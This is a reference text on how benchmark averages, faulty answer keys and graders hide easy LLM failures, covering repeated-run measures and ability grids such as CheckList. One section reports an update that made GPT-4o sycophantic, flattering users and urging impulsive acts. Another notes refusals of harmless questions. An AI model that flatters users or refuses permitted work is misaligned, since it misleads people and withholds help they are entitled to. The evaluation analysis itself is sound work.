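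Before running the prompts, the evaluator should write down the expected accuracy for each one. If no prompt has an expected accuracy of 95–100%, the list has no easy tests. A few failures on prompts that seemed certain to succeed are also more informative than many failures on hard ones, because they show that the evaluator was wrong about the model.

Old tests are worth rerunning whenever the model changes, including those that every recent model has passed. Rerunning them takes little work because the prompts and answers are already written. If an evaluator writes down a one-line reason for dropping a test or ignoring a known failure, the next evaluator will know the decision was deliberate.

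Somebody who does not know what each prompt was meant to test should read a sample of the answers. An evaluator who wrote a question about tax will focus on the tax, and may not notice that the model addressed its reply to the wrong company.

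## How average scores and faulty answer keys hide easy failures

An evaluator who includes the right easy questions in a test can still miss the failure when reading the scores. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and 20 of them ask which of two events happened second. A model gets all 20 wrong and answers the other 980 correctly. The answer key is wrong for 20 of those 980, so the model loses those points too and scores 96%. If it could put two events in order, it would have scored 98%.

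An evaluator looking at the 96% score would not guess that the model lacks a skill most children have. Chance alone gives a score like this a margin of error of about 1.2 points either way. Evaluators also expect a few mistakes in any answer key, and they have no 98% score to compare this one with. The score would be the same if the model had failed 20 unrelated questions instead.

Breaking the result down by subject helps only if the subjects are narrow. If the 20 questions belong to a group of 200 on reading comprehension, the model gets about 90% on the group, which looks like an ordinary weakness. The total score can even rise when a model loses a skill. An update that fixes 25 hard questions and breaks these 20 easy ones raises the score by half a point.

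Reading the wrong answers would expose the failure quickly. The grader marked 40 answers wrong, and 20 of them concern the order of events. An evaluator who reads ten of the 40 at random has a better than 99% chance of seeing at least two of those 20. But people have little reason to read them if they believe that the last few errors on an easy test are mistakes in the answer key.

### Real failures among faulty labels

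According to *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow et al., 2025), researchers call a benchmark saturated once scores level off, often at 90–95%. They blame the remaining errors on the answer key and move to a harder benchmark, so developers are never pushed to fix whatever real failures remain.

Researchers at MIT checked fifteen older benchmarks, taking random samples from many of the larger ones. They gave each question to several leading models, and a person inspected every question where at least one model's answer differed from the answer key. They corrected wrong keys and removed questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete. In one arithmetic problem, for instance, the first sentence gave the number of bags of cookies as 14, and the question was how many bags there were. The answer in the key was 2. The researchers named the cleaned sets platinum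 benchmarks and tested the leading models of early 2025 on them.

| Benchmark | Task | Average errors per model before cleaning | After cleaning | Share of errors due to the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Answering questions about a text | 26.4 | 2.3 | 91% |
| SVAMP | Short arithmetic problems | 18.8 | 4.3 | 77% |
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems | 10.1 | 5.2 | 48% |
| Winograd WSC | Saying what a pronoun refers to | 16.6 | 15.0 | 10% |
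| MMLU high school mathematics | Exam questions | 20.5 | 19.5 | 5% |

The usual belief was right about HotpotQA but wrong about the pronoun test, and no one could have learned this from the average scores. In one pronoun question, stirring coffee with a pen is a bad idea because "it" gets full of ink, and most of the models said that "it" was the pen rather than the coffee.

The errors that remained after the cleaning also helped the researchers find patterns that nobody had described before. When asked which of two events came second, several models named the first more than 85% of the time. This is nearly the same as the hypothetical failure at the start of this section, and it had gone unnoticed among errors that people blamed on bad labels.

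Vendrow and colleagues acknowledge that the cleaning could miss some errors. A person looked only at questions that some model got "wrong", so nobody checked a mistaken key if every model agreed with it. If the models misread a question the same way its author did, the error would remain.

### When the grader is wrong

A faulty key can also make a model look much worse than it is. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) noticed that leading models were getting low scores on advanced physics tests, while physicists reported that the same models worked well in practice. They recruited faculty and graduate students, mostly at Yale, to review six benchmarks. On four, the experts examined the questions on which the grader had rejected every attempt by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. On the other two, they reviewed all the questions within their expertise.

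The model was at fault in 19 of the 308 apparent errors. Another 194 came from a defective question or answer key, and in the other 95 the grader rejected a correct answer. In one of those 95, the task was to find the tension in a rope tied around three balls, each of weight *P*. The model answered *P*/(3√6) and the answer key gave √6*P*/18. The two are equal, but the grading program compared their form and gave no credit.

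Correcting a benchmark can raise a model's score simply by removing questions the model fails. On the physics part of a benchmark called Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6-Sol rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after correction. But the correction removed 86 of the 202 questions, all of which the model had failed in the runs used for the audit. Removing 86 questions that a model always fails would by itself raise a score of 47% to 82%. The removals may all be justified, but the corrected score doesn't show how the model would do on sound versions of those questions. CMT-Benchmark, a set of problems on the theory of solids and liquids, gives better evidence because the experts repaired flawed questions where they could and kept 49 of the 50. With the same grader, the model's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

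An evaluator who reviews only rejected answers will also miss wrong answers that the grader accepted. As a result, they will find only the grading errors that lowered the model's score.

Some of the remaining mistakes were simple, even though the tasks are not. In one problem, the model worked out the three numbers it needed, 48, 16 and 128, in all four attempts. It was supposed to add them, but each time it added 1/48, 1/16 and 1/128 instead. In another problem, it used the wavelength of light it had been told to leave out. An evaluator had little chance of noticing slips like these while they were mixed in with hundreds of false errors.

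### One try, any try and every try

Even with a perfect key, a single run per question gives an incomplete picture, because runs differ. Kelly and colleagues therefore ran each prompt six times and computed three measures. Let *n* be the number of runs and *c* the number of correct ones. Write C(*a*, *b*) for the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, which is zero when *b* is larger than *a*. Then

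pass@1 = *c*/*n*

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*)

pass^*k* = C(*c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*)

Pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* different runs, chosen at random from the *n*, is correct. It suits programming, where a user can test several attempts and keep one that works. Pass^*k*, the chance that all *k* are correct, suits a user who gets one answer each time and relies on it.

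If a model answers a prompt correctly on five of six runs, its pass@1 is 5/6, or 83%. Its pass@4, the chance that at least one of four runs is right, is 100%, because only one run was wrong. Its pass^4, the chance that all four are right, is 33%, because only five of the 15 ways to choose four runs from the six leave out the wrong one. The same six answers can therefore support a claim of perfect ability or of poor reliability.

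(A model whose true success rate was exactly five in six would get four in a row 48% of the time. The formula gives 33% here because it draws from a fixed set of six runs, but averaged over all the results that six runs could have given, it comes out at 48%.)

Four versions of the same task make a family. Multiplying their pass^4 values gives the chance that the model is right on all 16 runs, four for each version. If the model is right on every run of three versions and on five of six runs of the fourth, the family scores 33%. If it is right on five of six runs of every version, the family scores about 1%.

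### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind released the benchmark built on these measures in November 2026. Its researchers started from posts on X and Reddit that showed new models making elementary mistakes. They expanded these into 500 trial prompts and grouped them under 23 abilities, such as counting objects, putting lists in order and following an arrow in a picture. They then wrote new prompts for each ability. A prompt qualified only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four runs. It also had to be easy to explain, solvable without expertise, and absurd for a leading model to fail.

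This gave 321 prompts. For each one, the researchers wrote four variants that changed names, order or layout but not the task, again keeping only variants that some model had failed. They ended up with 315 families of five prompts.

Four people attempted each original prompt with pen and paper, without a calculator, a search engine or any AI. They were right 80.3% of the time, and the typical prompt took them a minute and a half. The researchers removed 64 families because fewer than three of the four people had solved the original. An audit then removed nearly half of the remaining families (115 of 251) for ambiguity, a wrong answer key, a variant that changed the task, or trouble with grading. This shows how hard it is to write even elementary questions without mistakes. The researchers then cut one variant from each family, which left 136 families of four, or 544 prompts.

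Eighteen models answered every prompt six times without tools, and Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the answers. Claude Fable 5.2, a model from a different company, reviewed the answers marked wrong and flagged about 3% as possibly defensible, so grading errors probably caused few of the failures.

| Model | Right on one try | At least one of a family's 16 runs right | All 16 runs right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
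| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 98.5% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

The five best models were right 96–98% of the time on one try. A gap that looks small there becomes large when every run must be right. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on one try and by 29.4 points on all 16 runs. (Refusals to answer harmless questions, which count as failures, cost Opus 4.4 of those points.)

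Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail these tasks for lack of ability, since nearly every family has at least one correct run. This is a lenient test, because a model that always fails one of a family's four versions and always solves the other three still gets 100%. On average, about half of the shortfall on the 16-run measure came from prompts that a model failed on all six runs, and half from prompts where the runs differed. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, made nearly all of its errors consistently. It scored 97.8% on one try, 97.9% when any of four tries could be correct, and 97.5% when all four had to be. This means that it failed roughly eleven of the 544 prompts almost every time, so trying again would not help a user with one of those prompts.

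Among the twelve best models, 61–85% of the families with any failure had failures in only one of the four prompt variants. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That variant had 78 wrong runs out of 108, while the other three had 11 in total. An evaluator who had written only one of those three would probably have reported that models can do the task.

Averages over all 20 remaining abilities also hide where the failures are. On the 16-run measure, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks and 69.9% on vision. Lowering the amount of reasoning cut the mathematical score to 55.1% but the vision score only to 66.8%. A model labeled about three quarters of all wrong answers as errors in seeing, such as miscounting or misjudging a position or direction. Many were near misses, such as a count that was off by one.

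### What choosing failed prompts does to these numbers

Every prompt had already caused at least one model to fail, so the scores almost certainly overstate how often models fail at easy tasks in general, by an unknown amount. The scores are also unfair to the models used to choose the prompts, since some of their failures in the first runs will have been due to chance. Kelly and colleagues mostly avoid this second problem, because 16 of the 18 models came out after they had finished collecting prompts.

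Selecting the prompts also inflated the human score. People were right 90.8% of the time on the 136 original prompts that were kept, up from 80.3%, but the researchers used the same answers to choose the prompts and to score the people. Even the higher figure is below the best models' score on one try. A person who was right 90.8% of the time, with random errors, would get all four prompts in a family right only 68% of the time. The 92.4% measures how dependable a model is, but it doesn't measure the gap between models and people, because the researchers did not test people on the variants or on repeated tries.

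In the study's most striking comparison, the accuracy of people and of models across 19 abilities had a rank correlation of −0.64, where −1 would mean that the two orders were exactly reversed. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Counting objects was among the easiest tasks for people and among the hardest for models. Some of this reversal is probably real, given how much trouble models have with pictures, but selection could also produce part of it. Where models are strong, a writer has to make a prompt trickier before any model fails, and more people will then get it wrong too. The figures for people also come from all 315 original prompts, while those for models come from the 136 that were kept. Testing both on easy questions chosen without reference to any model would show how much of the correlation remains.

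### The same model at 84.5% and 10.6%

GPT-5.5 was one of the models used to pick prompts for Humanity's First Exam, yet it answered 84.5% of the final set correctly on one try. People averaged 96.1% on ActiveVision, the test from *An Exam for Active Observers*, but GPT-5.5 got only 10.6%. Both tests consist of tasks that ordinary people can do quickly, so a model's score on "easy tasks" depends heavily on which ones the evaluator picks.

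Every task in ActiveVision requires looking at a picture repeatedly to scan for scattered items, follow a line through crossings, or compare shapes in different places. A program draws each puzzle, so the answer is known exactly. An image generator then makes the drawing look like a photograph, for example by turning tangled loops into ropes on driftwood. The generator could have altered a puzzle and made its answer key wrong, but people could not have scored so well if this had happened often. They took about 34 seconds per puzzle.

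Increasing GPT-5.5's reasoning from none to the maximum multiplied its cost per puzzle nearly a hundredfold but only improved its score from 2.4% to 10.6%. With no reasoning, it did no better with the picture than without it. When following a path, models usually went wrong within the first step or two. They also counted a smaller share of the items in more crowded pictures. Letting models write and run their own image-processing code raised scores to between 24.7% and 50.6%, but took 12 to 15 minutes per puzzle.

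There were only five puzzles of each kind, so a zero on one kind does not prove that GPT-5.5 can never solve it. The scoring also gave no credit for a count that was off by one, but the same rule applied to people. Neither point comes close to explaining the 85-point gap.

The models tested date from mid-2026 or earlier, and no results for later ones seem to have been published. The best current model would probably beat 10.6%, since GPT-6.2 Astra scored 90.2% on the vision families of Humanity's First Exam, with all 16 runs right, though those tasks involve less tracing and scanning. Some evidence suggests that newer models still fail at easy visual tasks. In its announcement *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), the AI company Elorian asked GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 whether two more white books would fit on a pictured shelf of law journals. The shelf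 had gaps with enough room for them, but each model said on all three attempts that there was too little space. The models also gave the same wrong answer every time when asked whether the chains on a horse-drawn plough were under load. Elorian chose these examples for display, so they can't be used to estimate how common such errors are. But an evaluator who checked only whether repeated runs agreed would have missed both errors, because all three answers matched.

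### An update that scored well

Scores can also look good because none of them measures what went wrong. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. This fits the definition of a simple failure only loosely, because praising a bad idea is not quite a wrong answer to a question, but people didn't need expertise to see the problem.

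OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through. The company's test sets, including those on behaviour, generally gave good results. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but their more specific worries were about tone and style. Nobody named sycophancy in the hands-on testing, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time, and none of the required pre-launch tests tracked sycophancy.

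OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the numbers and launched. The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The A/B test was a poor check because people often enjoy flattery. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training rewards, and OpenAI believes this helped weaken the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. The company was therefore judging the model partly by the kind of approval it had just rewarded in training, so a larger A/B test would have given the same misleading result with more confidence.

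Willison (2025), a software developer, thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting the automated tests and the A/B test overrule the testers' impressions. That is easier to say in hindsight, because testers may well have had vague doubts about earlier updates that turned out to be fine. OpenAI does not report how often that happened. A company that stopped for every uneasy feeling would release very little, but a vague doubt can be investigated quickly. A tester who thinks a model seems off could write twenty messages in which somebody proposes an obviously bad plan, and compare the old and new versions' replies. OpenAI has since said that it will let behaviour problems block a launch even when the metrics are good, and that it will test for sycophancy before release.

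### Reporting scores so that easy failures show

An evaluator can make failures like these visible without abandoning the average, mostly by publishing a few more numbers beside it.

1. Label every question with the narrowest skill it tests before running the model, and report the lowest-scoring skills with their counts. "0 of 20" is much harder to overlook than a two-point loss. A moderately low score needs a second look with fresh questions, though. If a model is truly right 95% of the time on each of 50 skills, with 20 questions per skill, there is a better than even chance that at least one skill will come out at 80% or below by luck.
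2. Run each easy prompt several times, and report how many the model always got right and how many it never did. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), a test of reading scientific images, does the first half of this. It gives each of 161 tasks to a model three times, and its leading model, Gemini 4 Carbon, was right all three times on 103 of them.
3. Write three or four versions of each easy task, and say which version failed.
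4. Read every answer marked wrong on an easy question and record whether the model, the key or the grader was at fault. Read a sample of the answers marked right as well, preferably including some on which all the models agreed.
5. When a model replaces an older one, list the questions that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, even if the total has gone up.
6. State how the questions were chosen, and whether any model's failures influenced the choice. Give the amount of reasoning and the tools allowed, since both can change the result on easy tasks by tens of points.
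7. Put the testers' unexplained doubts in the same report as the scores, with a note of what anyone did to check them.

For the invented test of 1,000 questions, the main lines of such a report would look like this:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| All questions, original key | 960 of 1,000 |
| All questions, corrected key | 980 of 1,000 |
| Lowest-scoring skill: which of two events happened second | 0 of 20 |
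| Wrong answers read, and who was at fault | 40 read: model 20, key 20, grader 0 |

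## Testing from a grid of abilities

A report can show that a model scored 0 of 20 on a skill only if someone wrote questions that test it. An ability grid helps an evaluator decide which questions to write. Its rows are abilities, such as understanding negation or the order of events, and its columns are kinds of test. The evaluator writes questions for each cell in turn, and an empty cell is much easier to notice than a question missing from a list.

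In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) adapted this method from software testing and called it CheckList. They suggested starting with ten rows: vocabulary, synonyms and antonyms, typos and other harmless noise, names, fairness, time, negation, what pronouns refer to, who did what to whom, and simple logic.

The three columns of CheckList's grid are types of test. A minimum functionality test is a set of short, easy examples, with known answers, that all test one behaviour. An invariance test changes something that should not matter, such as the city named in a complaint about an airline, and checks that the output stays the same. A directional test makes a change that should push the output one way. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make a model rate the tweet as more positive. Invariance and directional tests both check metamorphic relations, which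 are rules for how an output should respond to a known change in the input. Minimum functionality tests are the most useful for finding simple failures, because their examples are easy by design.

### From a template to a failure rate

Writing hundreds of easy sentences by hand is slow, so the evaluator writes a template (a sentence with gaps) and a list of words for each gap. A program then fills the gaps with every combination of words. One CheckList template for negation is "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}".

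Take a model that sorts airline reviews into positive, neutral and negative. An evaluator might fill the gaps like this:

- Negation: didn't, don't, can't say I
- Positive verb: like, love, enjoy, appreciate
- Thing: food, flight, seat, service, crew

This gives 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 sentences, from "I didn't like the food" to "I can't say I appreciate the crew". None of them is praise, so the model fails whenever it answers "positive". If it does so 22 times, the failure rate is 37%. The evaluator then breaks the result down by the words in each gap:

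| Negation | Wrongly rated positive |
|---|---|
| didn't | 1 of 20 |
| don't | 1 of 20 |
| can't say I | 20 of 20 |

The breakdown shows that the model handles ordinary negation well but misses one phrase every time, whereas the 37% alone suggests that it is unreliable on negation in general. The next templates should therefore include other indirect phrases, such as "I wouldn't say I".

Sixty sentences from one template are much weaker evidence than sixty separately written questions. Changing "food" to "seat" will seldom affect how a model reads the sentence, so the 20 failures are close to one failure counted 20 times. The overall failure rate also depends on which words the evaluator listed. If the list has nine indirect phrases and one ordinary one, a model that misses every indirect phrase would fail about 90% of the time. A template is good for finding a failure but provides little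 evidence of how often users will run into it.

Someone also has to read a sample of the sentences. If the evaluator adds "didn't expect to" to the list of negations, the program will write "I didn't expect to love the food", whose writer presumably did love it. The test would then count correct answers as failures.

CheckList's software saves some of this work by using RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, to suggest words that fill a gap in a sentence. For "I really ___ the flight", it suggests "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret", and the evaluator sorts them into positive and negative.

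### Negation in models that looked finished

Ribeiro and colleagues first ran their tests in November 2019. They tested sentiment analysis services, which rate text as positive, neutral or negative, from Microsoft, Google and Amazon. They also tested versions of BERT and RoBERTa trained on film reviews. On the template "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}", Google's service was wrong 76.4% of the time. Other kinds of negation gave these failure rates:

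| Example | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The food is not poor." | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% | 13.2% | 2.6% |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% | 7.2% |
| "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." | 98.4% | 100% | 100% | 74.0% | 30.2% |

The companies sold these services for exactly this kind of text, and nearly every sentence with the negation at the end defeated them.

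BERT's result best shows how such a failure escapes a benchmark. BERT correctly classified 91.5% of the benchmark's own sentences that contained a negation. Unlike a short template sentence, a film review with "not" in it usually contains other words that reveal the verdict, so a model can probably classify most such reviews correctly without understanding the negation.

A high failure rate in the negation row doesn't always show a real weakness. BERT also misclassified 98.4% of sentences like "This aircraft is not private", which are neutral. Its training data had only positive and negative labels, so it was never trained to answer "neutral".

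The same row also exposed failures on a different task. A larger BERT model, trained to answer questions about a passage, scored 93.2 out of 100 on its usual benchmark. When the passage was "Aaron is not a writer. Rebecca is." and the question was who is a writer, it answered "Aaron". It failed 67.5% of the questions built on this pattern.

### Five hours with a mature product

The researchers behind these results were testing other people's models and might have been more thorough than the owners. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore invited the team behind Microsoft's sentiment service to a session of about five hours. The team already had its own benchmarks for negation and emojis, and added new examples whenever it fixed a bug customers had reported.

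The researchers explained the grid without showing their own tests. The team thought of about 30 tests and had time to run about 20. Some covered cases the researchers had missed, such as hashtags like "#IHateYou" and implied negation like "I wish it was good". The team also added its own rows to the grid, including one for statements that are negative only because of what a customer expects, such as a hotel room having no air conditioning.

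The team found many bugs it had not known about and said it would adopt the method. However, the paper does not include a bug count, and there was no comparison group. Five hours of concentrated testing with two or three helpful researchers might have found many of the same bugs without the grid.

### Most of the gain came from the list

A controlled study gives better evidence. Ribeiro and colleagues asked 18 people with experience of language models to test a version of BERT that judges whether two questions mean the same thing. This model was more accurate than people on benchmarks. Each participant had two hours, including time to read the instructions. Six worked without help, six received short descriptions of the suggested abilities, and six received both the descriptions and the template software.

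| Average per person | No help | List of abilities | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Examples per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Serious bugs found | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

The participants rated how serious each bug was themselves, but a person who had written none of the tests gave nearly identical ratings.

People found four more serious bugs with the full tool than without help, and the list alone accounts for 3.3 of those four. People without help mostly tested typos, vocabulary and synonyms, which fits the earlier evidence that testers stay near what they know. A one-page list was enough to get people to test more widely. It also raised the share of tests that found a serious bug from 38% to about 54%.

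People with templates produced forty times as many examples per test and found 0.7 more bugs on average, a difference that could easily be chance with six people in each group. Templates may still help find particular failures, since Ribeiro and colleagues report that people without them often tested the right ability, such as negation, but with too little variety to trigger the failure. An evaluator with only an afternoon should still work through the abilities in the grid's rows before learning the software.

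### Asking a model what to test

If testers find most failures because of the list, a longer list might help them find more. *Beyond Testers' Biases* (Yang, Rustogi and colleagues, 2023) presents Weaver, a tool that uses a language model to suggest what to test. The tester enters a starting concept, such as "online toxicity". Weaver then prompts the model about 25 kinds of relation, including what types of it exist, what motivates it and how people do it. The answers, such as "spreading misinformation", become branches of a tree that the tester can expand. Weaver first shows about ten relevant but varied concepts to avoid overwhelming the tester.

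Twenty graduate students tested ChatGPT on stance detection, which means deciding whether a text supports or opposes something. Each student tested two topics, feminism and climate change, using Weaver for one and thinking of concepts unaided for the other. For each topic they spent 25 minutes testing and five minutes listing concepts worth testing later. A language model suggested individual test inputs in both conditions, so the only difference was whether students had help deciding which concepts to test.

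With Weaver, students identified 57.6% more concepts. To avoid counting variations on one idea, such as rising sea levels, as separate ideas, the researchers also grouped similar concepts into clusters, and students using Weaver covered 47.7% more of those. But students found about 11 failing tests with or without Weaver. Yang and colleagues expect the extra concepts to lead to more failing tests in longer sessions, because people without Weaver would run out of ideas. This is plausible, since the unaided students increasingly returned to clusters they had already covered, but 25-minute sessions are too short to confirm it.

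Weaver's suggestions also replaced some of the students' own ideas. On feminism, students using Weaver paid more attention to violence and rarely considered science and technology, which students without it raised more often. It is therefore better to write a list before asking a model for additions.

Yang and colleagues found that Weaver's trees contained 90.6% of the concepts on reference lists for four tasks. This figure could overstate Weaver's coverage because, for the two stance detection tasks, the reference list contained only concepts that the unaided students had thought of. A concept that both the students and the model overlooked could not lower the score. Some of the concepts Weaver missed were combinations, such as the use of fossil fuels in developing countries, although the tree usually contained each half.

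### A passed cell can still hide failures

*Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) describes AdaTest, a tool for adding tests within a row of the grid. The tester starts with a few examples on one topic, which the model may well pass. GPT-3 uses several of them to generate dozens more in the same style. AdaTest runs these on the model under test and lists the failures and near-failures first. The tester discards any with a wrong expected answer and keeps the rest as examples for GPT-3 in the next round.

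In one session, a sentiment model correctly gave "This is not good" no chance of being positive. Later rounds led to "I didn't think the pizza was any good", which it rated 28% likely to be positive, and then to "I didn't think the eggs were very good", which it rated 94% likely to be positive, a failure that a tester would probably not have predicted.

Ten experts used AdaTest and CheckList's templates for eight minutes at a time. They found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest, and a participant did worse with it only once. The researchers removed near-duplicates, but a process that models new tests on the last one that exposed a failure will still tend to find many cases of the same failure mode. The fivefold gain therefore probably overstates the gain in distinct failure modes.

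The location of the failures matters more for reading a grid. The participants found many failures on two topics where earlier CheckList tests had given failure rates of 4% and 0% for the same commercial service. For example, the model rated "I really liked this place" as positive but "I really like this place" as neutral. The cells had passed because the templates were too narrow.

Test results also depend on who writes the templates. Bhatt, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *A Case Study of Efficacy and Challenges in Practical Human-in-Loop Evaluation*, had five people write templates for a Microsoft model that detects offensive content. All five worked from the same written definitions of the rows. The model failed on 20% of the examples from one writer and 38% of those from another. The gap was much wider on negation, where one writer's templates gave a failure rate of 2.6% and another's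 gave between 32% and 46%, depending on the kind of negation. A third writer left the row on unsafe content, such as self-harm and illegal drugs, empty.

An evaluator who had hired only the writer with the 2.6% result would have reported that the model understood negation. Having a second person fill the same cells helps protect against this and adds a modest amount of work. The writers produced five to seven templates an hour, and a full set took between half a day and two days.

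Bhatt and colleagues then retrained the model on examples from the first writer's templates. Its failure rate on new examples from those templates fell from 38% to 4%. The rate also fell on the other four writers' sets, but only to between 6% and 19%. The score on the ordinary benchmark hardly changed. Once a developer has used a template to fix a model, the evaluator needs new templates from someone else to find out how much of the ability has improved.

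### Grids for newer models

Sentiment services give one of three labels, but a current chatbot can attempt almost anything, so recent grids have different rows. Each of the 20 rows in *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) is a type of trick question that a language model had already got wrong. Tang collected these types from earlier papers, online compilations and his own experiments, and wrote five questions for each. The car-wash question became a row on objects that have to travel with the person. One question in that row is whether to walk or sail to a repair dock 100 metres away when the boat needs repairing. Another row covers advice that relies on a broken device, such as googling how to fix an internet connection that is down.

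Tang gave the questions to eight Claude and GPT models. The best, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning, was right 80.3% of the time. On average, the models scored 40% on the row about objects that must travel, and the same on a row about looking at something from a place where it is not visible. They averaged 60.8% on negation, which the questions tested in trickier forms than the CheckList templates did. These models date from early 2026 or before, and stronger ones have since replaced them.

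Every model failed the same three of the 100 questions on every run and solved the same ten on every run. One row of the grid, on actions that defeat their own purpose, contained questions of both kinds. An evaluator who tested that row with a single question could have concluded that models always fail at such problems or that they never do, depending on the question.

Every model failed the same three questions. Tang does not identify them and did not test any people, so some of the questions may have a faulty answer key or be hard for people too. The paper reports ten runs per question, but its totals show 300 answers per model, which is only three runs. Each model's score for a row therefore rests on 15 answers, and one answer changes it by almost seven points.

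A model can also write the grid. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) had GPT-4o propose tasks for itself, write code to score them and discard proposals too similar to earlier ones. It kept 1,330 of 5,000 proposals, and a clustering program sorted them into 25 groups. Human reviewers judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid, and each task cost about ten cents to create.

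Some of the tasks exposed simple failures. Asked to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise them and replace "dog" with "cat", GPT-4o gave an answer that still began with "Dog". Even at the end, about one proposal in five was new, so the grid was far from complete. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 wrote the tasks instead, it covered areas that GPT-4o had not, many of them exotic, such as biology inspired by quantum physics. The researchers had asked for interesting new tasks, which may steer a model away from the dull ones where simple failures often occur.

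Programs help most when the grid has more than two dimensions. *Early External Safety Testing of OpenAI's o3-mini* (2025) crossed six writing styles with five forms of persuasion and 14 safety topics, which makes 420 cells. A program wrote 15 inputs for each cell, or 6,300 in all. At the speed of Bhatt's writers, a person would need 60 to 84 hours to write just one template per cell.

### Failures that belong to no row

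The main objection to a grid is that it finds only failures that fall under one of its rows. We can roughly test this objection by asking whether an evaluator who filled in CheckList's ten suggested rows would have found the six dated failures from the start of this reference.

| Failure | Nearest row | Would an ordinary test in that row find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring "not" | Negation | Yes |
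| Repeating glitch tokens | Typos and noise | Only by luck, if the noise included one of the strings |
| Recalling a fact in reverse | Logic | No. The test would put the fact in the prompt, where models can reverse it |
| Counting letters in a word | None | No |
| Comparing shapes in pictures | None | No. The rows cover only text |
| Drawing thirteen eggs | None | No. The rows cover only text |

The grid reliably finds one of the six failures, which researchers had already published in 2019. The two failures involving pictures are an unfair test, since Ribeiro and colleagues were designing a method for text and described their list as a starting point. But the grid also misses three of the four text failures. The reversal curse is the most worrying of these, because the model would have passed the tests in the logic row.

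The objection is largely right about new kinds of failure, because people write rows for abilities they already know can fail. Tang's rows, for example, are explicitly a list of past failures. A full table might even make evaluators overconfident, as the pruned fault trees did.

A grid can reveal failures that its author didn't know about. The Microsoft team already had a benchmark for negation but still learned more by testing it systematically. A list can also prompt ideas that are not on it. The team added its own rows, and the people in the 18-person study who received the list wrote tests that the researchers had not considered. A grid is therefore useful for finding unknown failures in known abilities, but it is a weak way to discover that another ability needs testing.

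Even a complete set of rows would leave out combinations of abilities. A model may handle negation and dates separately but fail on "not before Tuesday". Ten rows make 45 pairs, which an evaluator can just about cover, but a hundred rows make 4,950.

### Noticing a missing row

The best evidence of a missing row is a failure found without the grid. An evaluator can collect user complaints, screenshots from social media and colleagues' anecdotes, and try to file each one under a row. The evaluator can then add a row for any complaint that fits nowhere, and a new template for any complaint that fits a row the model passed. For example, when models' miscounting of the r's in "strawberry" became famous in 2024, anyone who tried to file it under CheckList's ten rows would have found that none covered counting.

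Evaluators can also compare the rows with a list made for a different purpose. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (Fang, Wo and colleagues, 2026) divides language-model abilities into 14 domains and 91 subskills. It also sorts 15,934 research papers into these domains and finds that six of the domains appear in fewer than 2% of the papers. For each subskill missing from the grid, an evaluator can add a row or write down why the subskill does not matter for this model. The rarely studied domains deserve the most attention, because existing benchmarks are least likely to cover them. However, the list draws on research into human thinking, so it may lack abilities that nobody thinks to study in people, such as repeating a meaningless string.

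With access to a model's internal workings, an evaluator can also look for concepts that the tests never activate. Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into thousands of features, each with a short description. They treat each feature as a concept and compute how well a benchmark covers it:

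coverage of a concept = its total activity across the benchmark's questions ÷ the average total for all concepts

The activity is first averaged over the tokens in each question, so long questions do not count for more. A score of 1 means average coverage, and a score near zero means the benchmark hardly covers the concept.

For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, ten common benchmarks together missed 314 concepts, about 1% of the total. One was the assistant explaining why it needs more information. An evaluator could add this as a row in the grid and easily test it by giving the model a request that lacks an essential detail, such as a train booking with no date, and checking whether it asks. But the method cannot find concepts that the model does not represent at all, and the model may well fail on tasks that need them.

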